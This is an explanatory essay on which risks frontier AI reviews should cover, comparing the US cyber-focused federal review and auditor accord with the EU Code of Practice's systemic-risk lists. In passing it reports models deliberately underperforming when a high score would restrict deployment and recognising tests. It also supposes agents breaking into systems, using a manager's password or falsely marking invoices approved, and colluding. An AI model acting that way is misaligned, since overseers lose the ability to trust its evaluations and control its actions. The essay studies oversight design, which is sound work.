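# Which Risks Beyond Cyber and National Security Frontier AI Reviews Should Cover

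## What a frontier AI review is and how its scope is chosen

A frontier AI review is an organised check of the risks of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments, the companies that build the models, and outside auditors all carry out such reviews. No reviewer can test for everything that might go wrong, so each one starts by setting a scope, which is a list of risk categories, or types of harm, such as cyber attacks or manipulation. The main federal review in the United States concentrates on cyber and other national security capabilities. But companies also use these models to answer customers, pay invoices and write research memos, and much can go wrong there that doesn't involve hackers or weapons. It is an open question how many of these risks a review should cover, and at what stage.

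### Models, systems and agents

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science written with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, describe frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task instead of one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define a frontier system more exactly, as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. They prefer this to a definition based on computing power or money spent, because capabilities bear more directly on risk. Under their definition, a model can stop counting as frontier as it ages, even if the offices that bought it are still using it.

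A model on its own only turns an input into an output. Developers turn it into a system by adding a chat window, filters or tools. When the tools include a browser, an email account or company software, the system can work as an AI agent, pursuing a task over many steps with little human input. A clerk who asks a chatbot for a letter reads the draft before posting it, but an agent with access to the mailbox sends the letter without that check. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect agents' errors to do more damage than a chatbot's. How much more depends heavily on the agent's permissions, which are often set by the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to work, and not by the developer who builds it. For example, the deployer decides whether the agent may only read the accounts or may also make payments from them.

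### Who reviews, and who acts on the result

The US government's tester is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its agreements with developers, as NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology) describes them, allow the government to evaluate models before and after public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) listed Google, Microsoft and xAI as partners in May 2026, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. Formally, the developer still decides whether to release a model, since Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a classified cyber benchmark but disclaims any mandatory licence. The testers still have influence. According to Brundage and colleagues, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, found safety issues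 before release that developers then fixed.

Developers also test their own models and can act directly on the results. Since 2023, several have published a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a document of if-then commitments under which the company adds security, restricts access or holds a model back if the model reaches a stated capability threshold. The frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared, as they stood in December 2025, differ in how strict the required actions are. Meta's ruled out release after a "high" result and required development to stop after a "critical" one. NVIDIA's response to its top risk score was a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee, which could be NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee.

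These commitments have had some effect. In 2025 several developers added stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. Their weakness is that the company judging whether a model is too risky to sell also wants to sell it. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating that judgement before release.

Outside auditors try to fill this gap. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. The board, executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full findings. Customers, investors and insurers would get a shorter version to help them decide whether to buy from, fund or insure the developer. Such audits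 barely existed when the proposal appeared, and in December 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as an ordinary user. An Illinois act of July 2026 requires yearly independent audits of large AI companies (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026).

### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what happens in use

Reviewers in all these places can choose from the same basic kinds of measurement. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when someone pushes it to do it. For an agent that handles supplier invoices, the tester might tell it to divert a payment and hide the change, inside a sealed copy of the office, and see whether it succeeds. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when nobody asks it to misbehave. The tester tells the same agent only to clear the backlog by Friday, includes one invoice that lacks a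 manager's approval, and watches whether the agent waits, asks or pays. Measurement of effects in use comes after deployment, when the company counts the wrong payments over a quarter, checks how long each went unnoticed, and finds out whether the clerks have stopped checking the agent's work.

Tests of a system's capabilities and tests of its propensities can give different results. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with high communication skills but a low tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion than its skills alone would suggest. The paper also models the difference mathematically. In the usual models of capability, which come from the statistics of exam questions, the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to the task's difficulty, so more ability never hurts. For a propensity, each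 task has a lower bound *b*<sub>l</sub> and an upper bound *b*<sub>u</sub>, and the system does well when its tendency *θ* lies between them. For example, an invoice agent would pay every bill if it had too little risk aversion and send every bill back to the manager if it had too much. The paper reports that, among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in how well they did their tasks.

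The measurement of AI propensities is a young science. The first four propensities on the new scale were risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026) adds further traits from psychometric work on AI. Release reviews don't need to screen for a preference for red. Brundage and colleagues note that outside evaluators increasingly test for more worrying tendencies, such as deception, but standards for these tests are still at an early stage.

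Capability tests have been around longer and can also mislead. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. A low score is evidence about performance, so it may mean that the model cannot do the task or that the tester never got it to try. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored lower than usual after being told that a high score would restrict their deployment. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. This is a particular problem for propensity evaluations, which are meant to show how a model behaves when its behaviour seems to have no consequences.

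Even a genuine score may be a poor guide to ordinary use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. In one of their examples, researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Data from real use closes much of this gap, but it arrives after the harm has occurred.

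### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

A review also has to choose which risks to measure. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three families. Malicious use covers intentional harm through fraud and other crime with AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyber attacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are failures of the system to work as its developer or user intended. They include everyday unreliability, such as invented facts or faulty code, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Systemic risks, in their sense, come from the widespread use of AI. Their two examples are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, which is people's capacity to form their own judgements and act on them.

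Cyber attacks and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents) fall mainly under malicious use, although a cyber attack counts as a malfunction when an agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to access. Economic risk, meaning harm to workers, consumers, markets or the wider economy, spans malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A forged invoice is malicious use, a loss from an agent's arithmetic error is a malfunction, and falling demand for junior staff is a systemic risk.

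Organisational risk, meaning harm to or through an organisation that hands work to agents, is even more scattered. Unnoticed errors fall under reliability and lost skills under human autonomy, while the question of who answers for an agent's mistake appears mostly among the difficulties of managing risk and assigning liability. A reviewer who used the three families as a checklist could complete it without examining what happens to a company that hands much of its paperwork to agents.

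The list also reflects a choice of scope. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all of which the 2025 edition had covered, so a harm's absence from the list is not evidence that the harm is small.

The word "systemic" in this scheme is easily confused with its use in the EU's AI Act, where "systemic risk" means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, whatever its cause. Help with a chemical weapon can therefore be a systemic risk under EU law, while Bengio and colleagues class it as malicious use and warn readers about the mismatch. "Structural risk" is a clearer name for harm that comes from many people and firms using AI and can't be traced to a single misuse or fault.

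### Three questions for choosing the scope

A serious harm can still be a poor subject for a review of a model if no one can trace it to the model or to its developer's choices. A review can lead to changes in a model, its safeguards or the terms of its release. If the harm would have been the same with any of these changes, the reviewer has nothing useful to recommend. Brundage and colleagues set a similar rule, that audits should focus on harms that follow directly from something a company did or failed to do.

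The rule is harder to apply than it looks because responsibility for an agent's mistake can be shared among the developer, the firm that built the application, the deployer and the user, and the companies keep private much of the information needed to tell who was responsible for what. When people say a mistake can't be traced, sometimes the only reason is that nobody outside the companies has seen the records.

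The scope of a review also depends on whether testers can measure a harm before release or only once the model is in use. Bengio and colleagues caution, for instance, that tests on real work tasks may not reliably predict what happens to jobs and wages, though they give some indication of which occupations are most exposed. A harm that shows up only in use may still deserve attention, but it belongs in monitoring after release. Waiting until then carries risk, especially for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall them.

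The remaining question is whether the result would change a decision, and whether another authority already makes that decision. A dangerous result on a cyber test can delay a release or limit who gets access. Other findings might matter more to a bank supervisor, a consumer protection agency or a labour ministry. If such a body has both the power to act and the data, a second verdict from an AI reviewer mostly adds cost. If it has the power but no access to the model, the reviewer could do more good by sharing test results than by issuing a verdict.

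Suppose a thousand companies run their invoice agents on one model, and it misreads a certain format of bank details. Bengio and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a fault in a widely used model spreads to the applications that depend on it. The fault can be traced to the model, but the resulting loss is hard to measure before release. A tester might catch the misreading, but the size of the loss depends on how many firms adopt the agent and how many keep a clerk to check its payments, and nobody knows either number on the day of release. The developer could fix the model if testing revealed the misreading, but a count of the firms that depend on the model would be more useful to a financial supervisor.

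## The US federal review of cyber and national security capabilities

The US government built its review of frontier models around hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic, a leading US developer, announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at attacking computer systems. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, writes that Mythos prompted the order in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress.

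The same skill is useful to defenders, who can have a model search their own software for holes and then patch them. Much of the order is about this defensive use. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for finding vulnerabilities and distributing patches, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, sometimes including the frontier models themselves. The order treats banks as possible victims of hackers but doesn't deal with a bank that hands its own paperwork to an AI agent.

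### How the order works, step by step

The third section of the White House order sets out the review. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can't see the tasks or the threshold, but the agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers where they see fit.

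The director of the NSA, the electronic intelligence agency, makes the decision. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department, but none of them can veto the decision.

Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, not the public launch. The partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, get the model early so they can strengthen their defences. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary from June, welcomed the cut because 90 days is longer than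 a product cycle.

The section ends with a disclaimer. Nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model.

The framework's cyber threshold determines both which models it covers and what testers look for. A model that was excellent at handling contracts and payments but poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, and the order would give the government no reason to examine it. Coding and office skills tend to improve together, so probably few of the very best models would be excluded this way. However, the models that are covered are still tested on hacking rather than office work.

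### CAISI's testing

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, was already testing AI models when Trump signed the order. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Anthropic and OpenAI were the first developers to give it access to their models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar shift in wider federal policy from AI safety, which includes building human values into a system, to AI security, which includes protecting systems from attack.

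The new agreements of May 2026 brought the number of developers to five, and CAISI renegotiated the two older ones to match Lutnick's directives. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

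Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This makes sense for a capability evaluation, because when a model refuses a request for help with a chemical weapon, the tester learns little about whether it could have helped. As a result, testers often work with a different version from the one companies will use for ordinary work such as accounting.

The agreements also cover "other research", so CAISI can look at more than weapons and hacking, but it has no instruction to do so. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for transparency about the tests, so the findings may not reach the public.

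### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the agencies had finished the order's voluntary framework by the August deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, described its tests as assessments of what a model can do in a cyberattack. Semafor, in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. Officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and several others on 4 August but did not publish the framework.

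Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people familiar with the briefing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. Nolan's source said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". "National-security risk" could cover more than the order's cyber threshold, or it could mean the same thing.

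Officials reportedly want to review models that are close to ready for launch. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs every access, and the developer's own employees may face limits on using it. Those limits matter because companies use their strongest models internally before anyone outside sees them.

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nolan points out that these include the Chinese releases that most worry US officials. The exclusion is also odd because testing before release is most useful for a model that nobody can recall afterward.

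The framework had still not been published by mid-October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that this left it unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the work of Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Why Conner calls it licensing

Conner's argument rests on events that followed the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes this as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Conner writes that, in practice, the controls forced the models out of public access altogether. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a preview limited to a small group of partners. The company said the government had requested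 this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July the administration was reported to have approved a broad release.

Conner argues that these steps together amount to a licence, though none does alone. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who sees it first and when the public can have it, and a company that saw what happened to Anthropic will not treat a request as optional. Others with quite different politics reached a similar view. The Foundation for American Innovation called the programme a de facto preapproval regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Kristian Stout, who thought the order sensible overall, warned in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that it could turn into gatekeeping that favours established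 firms. Hashim, Irwin and Ford wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to those models. It describes the order itself less accurately, because the compulsion came from export controls, a separate power that the order never mentions. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects mainly that it was taken without published rules, and he wants Congress to require disclosure and court review.

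If a bad result can hold up a launch, adding a risk category to the federal review gives officials another reason for delay, despite the order's disclaimer.

### The auditors due by 31 December

The administration then added a further check, which auditors hired by the developers are to carry out. On 29 September, after several incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX.

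According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have four layers under the accord: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors who receive the reports.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force). According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene its board committee.

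The auditors' job is to assess the controls, so what they examine depends on what the controls cover. Under the accord, the controls must monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning roughly whether it does what its developer intends, during both training and deployment. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says models should not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, also refers to alignment "around critical areas" and to models that get into systems unexpectedly.

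An ambitious auditor could read "alignment" broadly and ask whether a model misleads customers or hides its mistakes, but the accord doesn't require this, and the company picks the auditor. The auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards are due, each company sets those standards for itself, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, which takes the phrase "morally binding" from Trump, found no enforcement mechanism behind the accord.

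The task force may still widen its scope. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for its work. It commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Economic harm is not one of these areas, but the advisers could interpret accountability to include who is responsible for an agent's mistake.

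### The case for a narrow scope

One good reason to limit a federal review to a few dangers is expertise. The NSA knows how real attackers work, and it can build secret tests from methods that would teach criminals if they appeared in a public benchmark. Secret tests are also harder for developers to train for. No agency has comparable inside knowledge of how an AI agent might mishandle a supplier's invoice, and there is little reason to keep a test for that secret. The NSA's advantage depends on keeping its experts, however, and Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the government needs to rebuild its expertise.

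Another reason is that cyber capabilities are easier to measure. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) praises the order for providing a benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Testers can see whether a model gets into a target system, but nobody can run a comparable test of how it will affect wages.

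This argument works well against reviewing labour market effects but much less well against reviewing everyday errors. A tester can count wrong payments per thousand invoices just as easily as successful break-ins. It is harder to decide what error rate should worry a government. A firm with careful clerks could tolerate an error rate that might ruin a firm that had laid off its clerks, whereas a model that can break into a power company is dangerous whoever uses it.

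The review also has only thirty days, and developers submit models that are nearly ready to sell, so each added category could delay the release or make the testing shallower. Thirty days is too short to observe problems that take months to appear, such as clerks gradually ceasing to check an agent's work, but reviewers could still test models in a simulated office alongside the cyber tests.

Defenders of the narrow scope can also argue that other authorities should handle other harms, and the Congressional Research Service describes federal AI policy as relying largely on agencies' existing powers. Those authorities would still need the test results. The order lets the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers, but has no provision for sharing them with a bank supervisor. Since the Treasury helps run the review, it would not be hard to arrange for financial regulators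 to receive them.

Conner, one of the order's critics, worries that an administration could secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of its release. A review limited to hacking gives officials little excuse to do this. A secret review of manipulation or bad advice would have them judging a model's speech, and a president could abuse it far more easily. If the federal review is to cover those categories, it should probably publish its criteria first.

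### Objections to the review as it stands

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticizes the structure of the review more than its scope. She objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark has a flaw, no outside expert is in a position to catch it. The order assigns the work on the benchmark to three departments, which weakens her objection slightly, but the director still makes the final decision.

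Liu proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already work on cybersecurity under government contracts and have secure facilities. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. She accepts that this would take time and resources, but thinks the burden is manageable. She also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since nobody can tell why one company gets early access and another doesn't.

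Her plan would make the assessors independent of the developers but not of the Defense Department, which sponsors the research centres and contains the NSA. It would improve the measurement of hacking ability but would not address any other risk.

The Congressional Research Service says the review could have gaps in coverage if big developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review period is too short to find problems. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract attackers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objects to the secrecy, saying, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Representative Lori Trahan, who has sponsored one of the bills on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency in charge so that people can see and question its work.

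The secrecy also weakens the case for the narrow scope. A classified list of hacking tasks is easy to defend, but a secret definition of which models count is harder to defend because the public cannot judge whether the scope is narrow for good reasons or simply has not changed since Mythos prompted it.

### What the review would find out about an office agent

A company might handle its supplier invoices with an agent built on a model that has gone through all of these federal checks. The table shows what the checks would establish about that agent.

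| Question about the agent | Would the federal checks answer it? | Who would learn the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the underlying model attack computer systems? | Yes, through the classified benchmark and CAISI's tests | The government and probably the developer |
| Can the model help someone make a biological or chemical weapon? | Yes, if CAISI tests for it | The government and probably the developer |
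| Do the developer's controls stop the model from entering systems in unintended ways? | Yes, once the new auditors have done their work | The developer and its board committee |
| Can instructions hidden in a supplier's email take over the agent? | Perhaps; nothing in the order requires a test | The government and probably the developer |
| How often does the agent pay the wrong amount or the wrong supplier? | No | Nobody |
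| Does it wait when a manager's approval is missing, and does it report its own mistakes? | No, unless an auditor reads "alignment" broadly | Nobody, or the developer's board committee |
| Do the clerks still check its payments after three months? | No | Nobody |
| How many other firms rely on the same model for payments? | No | Nobody |

The review may test whether an email can hijack an agent, since CAISI tested for this kind of hijacking in its 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Even when the review does test for a risk, the company that installs the agent has no right to see the result.

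The checks can cover one way of doing a task and miss another. Suppose the agent is trying to clear an invoice that lacks approval. If it finds the manager's password and logs in as the manager, it has entered a system in an unintended way, which the accord's controls are meant to address. It could also get the supplier the same money by ticking the "approved" box in software it already has permission to use, and the checks would miss this because it involves no break-in.

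## The EU Code of Practice and its two lists of risks

The US checks would not cover an agent that marks an unapproved invoice as approved, but the European Union's might. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the law defines much more broadly than attacks and weapons. A Code of Practice explains how developers can meet that duty. It names four risks that they must always assess and sets out a procedure for deciding which others to add. How developers apply that procedure determines whether anyone reviews an accounting agent's mistakes.

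Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Developers that don't sign have to show compliance by other means (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The Code's safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

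### What the AI Act means by systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

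Because the definition covers only risks "specific to" the most advanced models, it can exclude a very large harm that older or weaker models could cause just as well. As the best models improve, a risk could also leave the definition without getting smaller, once many ordinary models can cause it too.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who chaired the drafting assumed this would affect only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

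### Four compulsory risks and an open list

Two of the compulsory risks are also covered by the US federal review: help with CBRN attacks or accidents, and "cyber offence", which means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks. The other two are loss of control and harmful manipulation. Samwald and colleagues describe manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at decision-makers with a lot at stake. That description probably excludes a sales agent that misleads one customer, but it might cover a model that could mislead millions.

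For all other risks, the developer lists those that could stem from the model and be systemic, analyses their characteristics, and decides which are systemic. The list must draw on five broad types of risk, which match the five kinds of harm in the legal definition. The Code adds examples that developers must consider, including economic security, concentration of power, privacy, public mental health, discrimination, democratic processes, the environment and non-human welfare. Jobs are not among the examples, but economic security could include them.

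Developers must also consider past incidents, monitoring data, and any relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office could therefore make every signatory consider a risk just by publishing a warning about it.

Once a developer identifies a risk as systemic, it has to write scenarios of how the harm could occur, test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm is, and keep monitoring after release. It can release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, that judgement must use measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. For a risk from the open list, the developer may use other criteria if tiers don't suit that risk.

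The tests are broader than the US ones. They can cover a model's propensities and effects as well as its capabilities, and they have to match the way people are likely to use the model, including the tools it will have. For an accounting risk, this would mean testing the model in something close to real accounting software. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. But a developer doesn't have to do any of this work for a risk it has decided is not systemic.

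### Tendencies that matter in an office

The Code also lists possible sources of systemic risk, and several of them describe an office agent quite well. Among the capabilities are operating autonomously and using tools. The contextual factors include the degree of human oversight and the number of businesses using the model. The propensities include these four:

- "Lack of performance reliability", as when an agent pays the same invoice twice.
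- "Lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. An agent that approves its own payments might be an example.
- "Colluding" with other AI systems, as when the purchasing agents of rival firms settle on a price between them.
- Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI systems, as when two agents in one company each leave a tax filing to the other.

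The US order has no comparable list. However, the Code treats these tendencies as possible causes of systemic risk, and developers don't have to assess any of them for its own sake. If a model is lawless in small ways that never add up to a systemic risk, the developer can note the problem and take no further action.

### A bookkeeping error, taken through the steps

Suppose a new model tends to record a customer's payment for a year's service as income straight away, when the firm should spread it over twelve months. Thousands of firms across the EU keep their books with agents built on this model. These firms overstate their profits, and their lenders believe the figures.

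The error easily qualifies for the developer's initial list if someone thinks of it, because it threatens economic security and the Code names unreliability as a source of risk. The developer then has to check it against three "essential characteristics" taken from the legal definition.

The first condition is that the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. This gives a developer a good argument for leaving out the bookkeeping error. Weaker models make such errors too, probably more of them, and errors also occur in spreadsheets. The error shows a lack of capability, so it seems odd to call it specific to the most capable models.

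A decent reply is that the danger comes from the mistake combined with the lack of anyone checking. Firms would let a model close their accounts alone only if it were right nearly all the time, and its remaining errors would then go unnoticed. On this reading, the risk does depend on advanced capabilities, particularly the ability to work autonomously for long periods. The Code's text allows either reading, but the narrow one is closer to the ordinary meaning of "specific to" and saves the developer work, so the error would probably be excluded at this step.

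If the risk were not already ruled out, it would still need to have a significant impact on the EU market. Wrong accounts at ten thousand firms might be enough, though not at ten. Under the Code, developers make projections from current adoption rates, so they can't dismiss the risk just because the model has no customers yet. The last requirement, that the impact can spread across the value chain, is easy to meet when many accounting products share one model.

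The link to advanced capabilities is much stronger for job displacement, because a model that can do most of a bookkeeper's work unaided threatens bookkeepers' jobs in a way that a model needing constant correction does not. Large job losses would also affect the EU market, and they could spread through all the products that use the model.

The difficulty is an earlier phrase requiring the risk to stem from "the model". If one developer held its model back, employers could buy a rival's and lay off the same people, so the developer could argue that the risk comes from AI in general. Even if it accepted the risk as its own, it would need a standard for how much displacement is acceptable and a way to reduce displacement. Of the Code's example safety measures, staged access is about the only one that might help, by giving workers more time.

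The Code also lists six "contributing characteristics" that inform the decision, without saying how many of them a risk needs. The two examples might score like this:

| Contributing characteristic | Widespread bookkeeping error | Job displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with the model's capabilities | Partly: errors become rarer, but firms check less | Probably |
| Grows with the model's reach | Yes | Yes |
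| Can happen quickly | Yes, within one accounting period | Unclear |
| Can set off other harms | Possibly, if lenders relied on the accounts | Possibly, if household spending falls |
| Hard to reverse | Usually not, since firms can correct their accounts | Often, for people whose occupation shrinks |
| A few actors or events can cause a lot of harm | Yes, a single faulty model update | No, many employers have to act |

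Testers could catch the bookkeeping error before release with a few hundred sample transactions, but it is more likely to fail the "specific to" requirement than job displacement, which no test before release can measure well.

The developer makes all these decisions itself. Before release, it must send the AI Office a Model Report describing how it identified risks, so officials can at least see whether it considered economic harm and how it reached its answer. The reports would also show whether any developer has taken an economic risk through the whole process, but the AI Office must respect commercial confidentiality when handling them. Outside evaluators are less likely to notice an omission, because under the Code they test for risks the developer has already identified.

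### The dispute over the optional risks

The first draft of the Code named six systemic risks. The second, from December 2024, separated systemic risks such as loss of oversight from "additional risks for consideration", which included harm to infrastructure and to fundamental rights. In March 2025 the third draft cut the compulsory list to the current four risks. It moved discrimination to an optional list that also included risks to the stability of the financial system, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*.

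Most of the protest was about fundamental rights rather than economic harm, but the same rule applied to both. Under the third draft, developers were to consider reasonably foreseeable optional risks, and to select one for further assessment only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected to this condition in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT argued that a model's scale matters as much as its novelty, since a model underlying thousands of products can multiply an existing kind of harm.

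CDT also disputed the claim that rights risks are unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models were more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English, even though they processed the dialect better. This shows that a harm can grow with capability without being new, but it doesn't settle whether the harm is "specific to" the best models.

The politicians who had negotiated the Act were angrier. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, that they had never intended these assessments to be voluntary. They thought the drafters had confused how the Act classifies a model with what its developer must then assess. Advanced capabilities are one reason the Act might classify a model as posing systemic risk, but once it does, they argued, the developer must assess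 every systemic risk the model poses.

They had some support in recital 110 of the Act, an explanatory passage that mentions negative effects on "public and economic security". But their letter quoted only the second half of the definition in Article 3(65), leaving out the condition in the first half that the risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities". A recital can help to interpret an article but can't remove a condition from it. The negotiators may well be right about what they intended, but the text they agreed on is narrower than their account.

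The drafters answered that the optional risks were serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as those on data protection and online platforms. CDT reviewed these laws and found gaps. The risk assessments in the Digital Services Act, for example, apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems apply to finished products in certain fields, and a company that builds such a product often can't repair a fault in the underlying model.

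This second gap matters for office agents. An accounting agent may well fall outside the high-risk fields, in which case those rules would not cover it. Even where they do apply, the duty on certain deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights starts only on 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

The final Code gave the objectors part of what they wanted. Developers now have to search the five broad types of risk and report how they did so, and "economic security" is among the examples. But the "specific to" condition stayed, so a developer can carry out the search properly and still end up with only the four compulsory risks. In the statement that accompanied the final text, the chairs asked the Commission to go further and state that the obligations cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. If the Commission agreed, the obligations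 would almost certainly not cover the bookkeeping error.

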